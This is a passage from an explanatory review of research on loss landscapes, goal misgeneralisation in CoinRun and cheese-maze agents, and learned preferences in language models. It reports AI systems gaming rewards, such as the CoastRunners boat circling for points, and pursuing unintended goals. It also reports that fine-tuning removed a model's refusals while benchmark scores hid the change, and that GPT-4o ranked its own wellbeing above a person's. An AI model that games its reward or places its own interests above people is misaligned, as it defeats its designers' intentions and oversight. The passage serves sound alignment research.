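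Later work casts doubt on how reliable these methods were. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bug in Garipov and colleagues' training script limited the method to networks that were already close together. When Tian and colleagues ran Draxler and colleagues' program four times, the highest loss on each path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. A trained network of this kind has a loss of about 0.01 and an untrained one about 2.3, so these paths crossed substantial barriers.

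Tian and colleagues' own method moves one layer, or a few, at a time:

1. Move the layer's weights slightly towards those of the destination network.
2. Rescale them to restore their original spread, because averaging unrelated weights pulls them towards zero.
3. Train the network for a few steps to bring the loss back down, and rescale again.
4. Repeat until the layer is close to its destination, then include the next one.

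The highest training loss on a path between two 18-layer networks was 0.006. The method also connected networks of several newer designs, including a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. The 2018 conclusion has therefore held up better than its original evidence.

In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), Yao, Zhang and Tian extended the method to a model that generates pictures of flowers and to one that matches pictures with captions, although some layers did not reach their target weights. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports ten successful repetitions for small networks that add numbers modulo 97, with accuracy above 99.85% all along the paths. It conjectures that all the low-loss settings for this task form one connected region.

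Testing pairs cannot prove that, however many succeed. Huang and Deng cite a proof that the settings with a loss below any given level form a single connected region in sufficiently large networks built from units that pass on only positive inputs, or from similar units.

### Straight paths and reordered units

Straight lines fail partly because a network's units have no fixed order. For example, a network might add the outputs of two hidden units, each of which passes on only positive inputs. With input weights (1, −1), the network computes the absolute value of its input, because one unit handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones. With input weights (−1, 1), the units swap roles and the network computes the same thing. Averaging the two settings gives (0, 0), which makes the network output 0 for every input. Swapping the second network's units before averaging removes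 the problem.

A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and there is no reason for separately trained networks to arrive at the same one. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, defines the *loss barrier* between two networks as the highest loss on the straight line between them minus the average loss of the two ends. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), straight low-loss paths are typically absent between the raw weights but often appear once researchers account for such symmetries.

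Transformers have symmetries besides the order of their units, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses these to reduce the barrier. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) report near-zero barriers for medium-sized language models and small barriers for models with billions of weights.

The distance between two networks' weights is therefore a poor guide to how similarly they behave. Two networks can be far apart and compute the same function, like the two that compute absolute values. Networks in the same connected region of low loss can also respond differently from each other to unfamiliar inputs, like the toy models at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

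### Basins in large language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested how far they could move a language model's weights before its abilities suffered. They made increasingly large random changes to the weights of models with about eight billion weights and measured scores in general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests. The scores stayed almost constant until the changes reached a certain size, then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the region of nearly constant scores a *basin*, which is different from Flint's basin of attraction.

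Larger models had larger basins, while a model with half a billion weights had a smooth slope instead of a basin. For one of the larger models, Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that moving the weights a given small distance in a random direction leaves the refusal score unchanged more than 90% of the time. But moving along the most damaging direction they could find made every ability collapse almost at once.

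These basins depend on the choice of measure. A benchmark marks each answer right or wrong, so a model can become less confident without its score falling. When Chen and colleagues used a measure based on the probabilities that the model assigned to answers, the landscape was smooth. They argue that right-or-wrong scoring does not fully explain the basins, because the wording of the answers often changed within a basin while the final answer stayed correct. Still, the flat floor is a feature of the benchmark scores, not of the loss that the developers minimised.

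A basin can protect one ability without protecting another. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) for ten steps on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Its refusals collapsed quickly, but its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact, so anyone monitoring only those scores would have missed the change.

### Equal loss with different cues

The toy models differ in which feature they use. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied the same difference in image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position depended on the category, so that a network could classify a picture by either its content or the box's position. Networks trained on pictures with boxes came to rely on them, because a box is easier to detect than an aeroplane. Networks trained without boxes learned to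 use the content and ignored boxes added later. Both kinds of network have a low loss on training pictures with boxes.

To find out which cue a network used, Lubana and colleagues changed one cue and kept the other. They removed the box, moved it to a random position, or replaced the photograph and kept the box in place. They call two networks *mechanistically similar* if the same changes leave their performance unaffected.

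Lubana and colleagues found curved paths of low loss between networks that used the box in a picture and networks that used the picture's content. They found no straight paths of low loss between them, even after reordering the units. Along a curved path, the loss on pictures with informative boxes stays low while the network's reliance on the boxes changes, so this loss does not reveal the change.

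Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks rely on different cues whenever no straight low-loss path connects them, after allowing for symmetries. They demonstrate this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. The reverse does not hold, since the toy models at (1, 0) and (0, 1) use different features even though a straight line of zero loss connects them. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models.

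They then tried to stop the network from relying on boxes by fine-tuning it on 2,500 pictures without any. In the runs below, 60% of the original training pictures had boxes. The right-hand column shows results for their own method, *connectivity-based fine-tuning*.

| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the category | 98.4% | 71.5% |
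| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Original box, different photograph | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The first three rows give the share of correct answers. The last row gives the share of answers that matched the box, which would be about 10% for a network that ignored the box. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still followed the box in most cases, although it would have scored slightly higher than the alternative on a test with clean pictures.

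The toy model suggests a reason. Suppose someone takes the model at (0.2, 0.4), with colour on the larger scale, and fine-tunes it only on grey toys, for which colour is 0. The gradient for w₂ is zero, so w₁ rises to 1 and w₂ stays at 0.4. The model then classifies blue balls correctly, but only narrowly, with an output of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Clean examples can strengthen the intended cue but don't directly weaken the other one. Lubana and colleagues' networks usually still relied on the box over the intended cue.

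Fine-tuning did change the cue in some cases. It worked with large learning rates, although these tend to damage what the network has already learned. It also worked when every original training picture had an informative box, because the network had learned nothing about the content and had to start from scratch.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning adds two terms to the loss. One pushes the new weights to a place where a barrier separates them from the old ones. The other penalises differences between the network's average internal responses to pictures with and without boxes. The method therefore needs pictures with boxes and someone who knows that the box is the problem. It was less successful on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. When 90% of the original training pictures had boxes, 46% of the network's answers still followed the box after fine-tuning.

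### What a low loss determines

A low loss means a network's outputs are close to the labels on average over the training examples, but the average can hide a consistent error. If 1% of the toys break the pattern, the model at (0, 1) misclassifies every one of those toys and still has a loss of only 0.04.

A low loss by itself determines very little about a network's output on inputs outside the training distribution. The output for a blue ball depended on the starting weights, the scale of the features and the path of descent, none of which can be read from the value of the loss. Someone who knew that colour was on the larger scale and that training started at (0, 0) could still have predicted that colour would determine the output. Lubana and colleagues likewise expected their networks to rely on the box, because networks tend to learn the simplest cue that works.

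A classifier that relies on colour has learned an unintended rule, but this does not give it an emergent goal, because it labels toys without steering towards anything. An agent's policy is also a setting of weights, and training can leave its response to new situations just as undetermined. But a policy chooses actions, so an agent that has learned an unintended cue may steer towards whatever that cue indicates.

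## Agents that pursued something other than the reward in CoinRun and a cheese maze

A trained agent can do something its designers did not want because the reward fails to express what they intended. The agent then scores well while doing something useless. This can also happen when the reward is right, if the agent learns to pursue something else that earned just as much reward in training. Such an agent scores badly once conditions change.

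### A boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced.

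The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. The agent was pursuing the specified goal, so the problem was in the specification, as it would have been with the circuit design that put everything on one chip.

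*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to *reward shaping*, the practice of rewarding steps on the way to a goal so that the agent learns faster. The targets in the lagoon gave the boat points on every lap. Shaping can change which policy is best. A designer can avoid this by giving every position a fixed value and rewarding the agent only for changes in that value. A boat that moved from a position worth 20 to one worth 30 would gain 10 points, then lose them on the way back, so a full circle would earn nothing.

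Krakovna and colleagues add that better training algorithms can make such mistakes more harmful. A weak algorithm might never have found the lagoon and might have learned to race instead.

### Rewards that mix means with ends

Hitting targets was supposed to be a means of racing well, but the score treated it as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how little of this confusion it takes to ruin an outcome. Their example has three states, which the agent visits in order. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one the agent actually optimises. The proxy differs only in giving a small reward for the means. The result holds for a wide range of numbers, including these:

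| State | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | Wait, or try to move on, which takes 98 steps on average |
| Means | −1 | 1 | Stay, or move on at once |
| End | 20 | 20 | Return to the start |

An agent that keeps going round takes 100 steps per round on average and earns 19 in true reward and 21 in proxy reward each round, or 0.19 and 0.21 per step. An agent that stays at the means for ever earns −1 per step in true reward, the worst possible average, but 1 per step in proxy reward. Optimising the proxy therefore produces an agent that never reaches the end again. With these numbers, this happens whenever the proxy reward for the means is above about 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for the end.

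The example depends on the agent being unable to reach the rewarding state often but able to stay at the means to it indefinitely. CoastRunners is similar, because a boat finishes a race only once but the targets keep reappearing.

A program that learns a reward function from people's choices can make this mistake just as a designer writing one by hand can. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. According to Marklund and colleagues, common methods of reward learning don't distinguish between these reasons, so they tend to assign reward to whatever people expect to lead to something good.

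They cite an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. To complete the level, the agent had to get past a ladder and fetch a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward function rewarded it for being there.

### The coin that moved

A better reward could have prevented all these failures, but in CoinRun the reward was already correct. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their agents a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin lay at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall.

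They then tested the agent in levels where the coin was placed randomly. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end of the level. It behaved much like the agent in Mikulik's thought experiment, with the end of the level corresponding to the red door.

Counting coins alone hides much of this failure, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a policy that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. They suggest that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and didn't get stuck. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind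 the agent.

The agent in a maze game called Keys and Chests failed in a different way, by learning to pursue a means to its reward. It needed a key to open each chest, and Langosco and colleagues rewarded it only for opening chests. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the tests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it even tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

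### How many exceptions training needs

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents went after the coin far more reliably if just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They also found that when they placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

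In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it usually lay in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the agents kept going to the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in about 10% of levels, a higher share than CoinRun required. In another version, the cheese usually lay on a dish, so the agents might learn to look for the dish instead. Placing the cheese away from the dish in 1% of levels was enough to prevent this.

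If the cheese is rarely away from the corner in training, an agent may still learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce this agent. The toy classifier had the same problem when only 1% of toys broke the link between shape and colour.

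Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose training on *regret*, the difference between the best possible result in a level and the agent's actual result. A second program keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so training concentrates on those levels. The researchers prove that a policy close to the ideal by this measure is equally close to the best possible return in any mixture of levels from the same range.

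In their experiments, all the regret-based versions learned to find the cheese when it was away from the corner in only 1% of levels. The best version still worked at 0.001%, the smallest share they tried, but it used exact calculations of the best possible result, which are rarely available. In a variant of Keys and Chests, a version that had to estimate the best result did worse than ordinary training. The method also requires a correct reward in the rare levels and some way of generating them.

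### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

An agent can also score badly because it no longer does anything sensible, like a robot that walks into walls. Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralisation that excludes such breakdowns. Under their definition, a policy misgeneralises if it meets two conditions in the new environment:

- It earns little reward.
- On average over its trajectories τ, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

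A trajectory, τ, is a record of what the agent did and what happened. The first probability, p_agt(τ), is how likely the trajectory would be if the agent were pursuing some goal. To calculate it, the researcher lists candidate reward functions, works out how likely the trajectory would be under each, and averages the results, weighting each function by how plausible it seemed beforehand. The second probability, p_dev(τ), is a similar average over "devices", or rules of behaviour that don't optimise anything.

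Langosco and colleagues tried this on a small grid, where each candidate goal was to reach a particular square. One policy had learned to go to a fixed square and kept going there after the researchers moved the goal. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was goal-directed. Another policy had memorised a route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. Its probability of being goal-directed was 0.07.

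The result depends on which candidate goals the researcher lists and how much weight they give each one. The calculation also quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In CoinRun, the evidence for a learned goal comes instead from observing the agent and testing it in altered levels.

Incompetent behaviour and competent pursuit of the wrong outcome need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two models, one of how the world changes and one of how much reward each outcome would bring. Improving the first model should reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the second is systematically biased, improving the first may only make the agent better at pursuing the wrong outcome.

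### Two goals that training cannot tell apart

In the original CoinRun levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end required the same behaviour. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a general result about such cases in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training distribution.

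Their lemma concerns a training procedure that may return any agent that performs optimally in training. If the training environment does not distinguish the intended goal from another goal that differs substantially elsewhere, the procedure may return an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. Such an agent can still behave optimally in training, which is all the procedure requires.

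The lemma establishes only that training *may* produce such an agent. It assumes a training procedure with no bias towards any of the agents that do equally well. Real training has biases. The toy classifier, for example, came to rely on colour because colour was encoded with larger numbers. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that depend on simple features or give more frequent feedback. Such biases might favour the intended goal in one environment and a different goal in another.

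The lemma also does not cover environments that are only nearly ambiguous. If even one level has the coin elsewhere, the two goals have different optimal policies and the lemma's condition fails. The maze experiments show that an agent can still learn the wrong goal in practice, because training only approximately maximises reward.

When two goals fit the training data equally well, choosing between them requires other information. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, used a proprietary method that let an agent explore 50 new CoinRun levels without reward. The method then produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. With that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that maximised the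 average of the two functions.

### Inside the cheese-maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. They placed the cheese within a region in the top-right corner, and used a different size of region for each network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of these networks in detail. It has 3.5 million weights, takes a picture of the maze as input, and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay still. During its training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region.

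Mini and colleagues tested the network in about 5,000 mazes with cheese outside that region. In each maze, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a point called the *decision square*. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. In most of the others it went towards the corner, but sometimes it went to neither.

They then tried to predict from the maze alone whether the agent would reach the cheese. Three features were useful:

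- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. A statistical model using all three predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese.

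The third feature is surprising because the agent cannot walk through walls, so if it were looking for the quickest way to the cheese, only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close. They are less confident about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps. Among 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes, four showed no effect or the opposite one.

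To find out how the network represents the cheese's location, Mini and colleagues looked at its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a picture. About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid of activations, for 32,768 activations in all. Each grid roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By inspecting the grids, they found 11 channels with high activations near the cheese.

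They tested these channels by *resampling*. While the network processed one maze, they replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry information about where the cheese is, the replacement should matter most when the cheese is in different places in the two mazes.

| Channels replaced | What they measured | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
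|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 channels | How often the likeliest action at the decision square changed | 11% | 40% |
| The 11 channels | Average change in action probabilities across the maze | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | The same average | 0.60% | 0.54% |

In the bottom two rows, the right-hand column comes from mazes with the cheese in a random place. The first row is good evidence that the channels influence the choice between cheese and corner. But if the channels encoded only the cheese's position, replacing their values with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place should have changed nothing. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the averages across the maze are weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

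They could also redirect the agent by editing the channels. Setting a single activation to a high value often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

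A further experiment changed how strongly the agent responded to each target. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference as the agent moved. This made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were absent. Adding the difference did not make it more likely to go there. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. Subtracting the cheese difference while adding the corner difference produced both effects.

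### One wrong goal, several goals or a set of habits

It is reasonable to describe the CoinRun agent as pursuing a single wrong goal, but hard to say exactly which one. The agent was trained with two components, a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come and an *actor* that chooses the actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

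The critic therefore assigned high value to the wall, while the actor moved right. Neither had learned to seek the coin. An observer who took the agent's goal to be whatever its critic valued most would have expected it to stop at the wall. "Move right" is a better predictor of the agent's behavior, but it describes a direction rather than a destination and is hard to distinguish from a habit of moving right while avoiding obstacles.

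The maze agent responds to both the top-right corner and the cheese, so a single wrong goal does not explain its behaviour. If its only goal were the corner, it would not have left the route there so often to reach the cheese, and changing the cheese's apparent position would not have redirected it. Its training suggests why it responds to both. An agent that went only to the corner square would often have missed cheese elsewhere in the 5×5 region. Going to the top right and then to any nearby cheese would have worked every time, and so would going to the cheese wherever it was, so training gave the network little reason to favour either policy.

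The other networks support this explanation. Those trained with the cheese in the corner square, or in a 2×2 region, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. During training, they had hardly needed to search for the cheese once they reached the corner.

Mini and colleagues describe their network as having "multiple context-dependent goals", the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. A long enough list of goals and contexts will fit any behaviour, but this description is informative because three simple features predict much of what the agent does. The editing experiment provides separate evidence, because changing one activation redirected the agent much as changing a few bits would redirect Flint's robot, though less reliably.

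The agent might instead have a set of habits, such as moving towards cheese that looks close and otherwise heading up and to the right. The effect of straight-line distance fits this description better than it fits a search for the quickest route. The network also has no memory, so it chooses each move from the current picture and cannot retain a goal it chose earlier. This does not rule out a goal, because a route planner could also recompute its route at every step.

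The maze agent seems better described as having several goals, provided that a goal need not involve planning. The network represents where the cheese is, and changing that representation changes where the agent goes, often over a series of moves. A habit of heading up and to the right would not explain this. The evidence that the corner is a goal is weaker, because Mini and colleagues did not find a comparable representation of it that they could move from place to place.

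It would also be useful to test whether the agent would take a detour, but these mazes don't allow it because they have no loops. Each square has only one direct route to it, so blocking that route leaves no alternative. In a maze with loops, an experimenter could close the shorter of two routes to nearby cheese and see whether the agent took the longer one.

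## Preferences that training did not define, in maze agents and language models

Training kept the cheese close to the top-right corner, but the cheese-maze agent later often had to choose between the two. Most agents will face choices that training left open. A reward for reaching a red cross, for example, doesn't determine whether the agent will go to a red ring or a blue cross when a maze contains both.

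Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured many such choices and found them fairly consistent. Other researchers have asked language models which of two outcomes they prefer and found consistency in the answers. In both cases, "prefers A to B" means only "chooses A more often than B", which leaves open whether a goal produces the choices.

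### One object in training, two in the test

Brown and Young trained agents in 8×8 mazes, with a new maze for each episode. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. The episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the goal. The goal had one of three colors (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which gives 12 possible goals.

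They trained one agent on each goal, then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy further on a different red or black goal. This produced 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents including the originals.

Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added green objects, circles and hollow diamonds to the training colours and shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent for 100 episodes with each pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. For an agent trained on a single goal, 253 of the pairs did not include that goal, so its reward had never favoured either object in those pairs.

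### A score for every object

To test whether an agent's choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score s and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

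The formula limits which choices can occur together. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C equally often. Under the formula, the odds multiply, so the agent must choose A over C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If it usually chose C over A, no set of scores would fit all three pairs. With only 24 scores to account for 276 pairs, a good fit is not guaranteed.

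Brown and Young split each agent's pairs into four parts and predicted each part using scores fitted to the other three. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties, in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. It also covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

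### Strong features, old goals and the order of training

Brown and Young also averaged the scores over all objects with a given feature and found that shape usually mattered more than colour in what the agents had learned from their goals. The cross was the strongest feature and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

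Goals from the first stage persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage of training also limited what the agent learned in the second. When an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

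### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young developed *latent policy gradients*, a method for predicting an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The method replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten *latent variables*, w, and simulates how training would change these variables.

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten ones and zeros, which record whether it has each of the four colours and six shapes.
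2. Compute the object's value, v = φ · Sw. The *saliency matrix* S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the value of others.
3. Turn values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a first is exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate the first stage by moving w uphill, in 100 small steps, on J = p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) is its entropy, which is largest when p is one half. The second term keeps p from approaching 1, and τ sets its strength.
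5. Simulate any second stage in the same way, starting from the w that the first stage produced.

A separate program compares the predicted choices with the observed ones and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. All agents share the same 57 adjustable numbers.

When the goal is the only object in the maze, the slope of J has a simple form:

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

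Training always moves w along Sᵀφ and stops when v reaches 1/τ. All the settings of w that give the goal this value form a *hyperplane*, which is a line with two latent variables and a plane with three. Since Sᵀφ is at right angles to the hyperplane, training that runs to completion moves w to the nearest point on it, which is called a *projection*. A second stage projects the result onto the second goal's hyperplane.

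A made-up example shows how this explains the findings. Suppose every feature starts with a value of 0, training on one feature doesn't affect any other, and the goal's value must reach 4. Suppose also that the cross has a strength of 3 and every other feature has a strength of 1. The projection then divides any shortfall in the goal's value among the goal's features in proportion to their strength.

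| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Red diamond | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the third row, red is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, so red and the cross split only the remaining 2. The cross gets 1.5 instead of 3, and the diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Reversing the order leaves the cross at 3. In the last row, the goals share no feature, so reversing them would change nothing.

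The toy classifier of balls and blocks relied mostly on colour for the same reason. Colour was recorded in numbers twice as large as those for shape, which gave it four times the strength.

Brown and Young fitted the method to their agents and found strengths of 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. These strengths are consistent with the behaviour of the agent trained on a red diamond, which preferred red objects. The next table compares the method's predictions with those of simpler versions. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones and is 0 for a perfect prediction.

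| Method | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every result | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's earlier goal clearly matters, since predictions from the last stage alone are much worse. The order of the stages matters much less on average, though it has a large effect for some pairs of goals. The error rose only to 0.153 on agents left out of the fitting, so 57 numbers seem to capture something general about these agents. Fitting scores separately to each agent's choices would reduce the error to 0.092.

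The method identified the favoured object in 88% of pairs that were not near-ties, or 79% on a version of the measure that excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object. All the agents had the same type of network and training algorithm, and Brown and Young did only one training run for each sequence of goals. The strengths of particular features would probably differ in another kind of network.

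### Language models choosing between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied a similar analysis to language models, which chose by answering a question instead of walking to an object as a maze agent does. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders.

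Their scoring model, a *Thurstonian* model, treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. The curve is almost the same shape as the logistic one, but outcomes can also differ in how variable the choices about them are.

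The fit improved with the size and general ability of the models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chose x over y, y over z and z over x. If the choices were random, a quarter of triples would form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

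Some of the values were ones no developer would have chosen. Mazeika and colleagues compared lives in different countries by fitting a curve, a·ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. They estimated roughly this exchange rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a similar one between atheists and Christians. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, these rates are sensitive to error. If a is 1, an error of 0.7 in b would double or halve the rate.

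Further training can change such choices to reflect a preference that someone specified. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Wording, option order and neutral answers

A model's answer may depend more on the question's form than on the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this by translating the questions into other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them and relabelling the options. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these changes in GPT-4o and a smaller version of it.

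*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found less stable results when five models answered questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for an answer's text instead of its number, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys.

The two results are compatible. A correlation across 500 very different outcomes depends mostly on large differences, and rewording is unlikely to move an asteroid strike above a kayak in the ranking. Rewording could still reverse the order of two outcomes that are close together, and the comparisons between nationalities may depend on such small differences.

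The order of the options also affects the model's choices. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and always chose the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret a constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they count it as a 50–50 choice by averaging over both orders, which made the utilities fit better. A bias towards "A" that decides only close cases would produce the same pattern, but under either interpretation the two options have nearly equal utility.

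A more serious problem is that models could not decline to choose. When Khan and colleagues let a model express indifference, the main findings of *Utility Engineering* about the value of different lives did not replicate. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models with "Equal preference" and "Depends" among the possible answers. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. "Depends" may not mean indifference, since a person with firm values might also want more information. But a forced choice can produce a strict ranking where the model would otherwise give none.

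### Small changes to the outcomes

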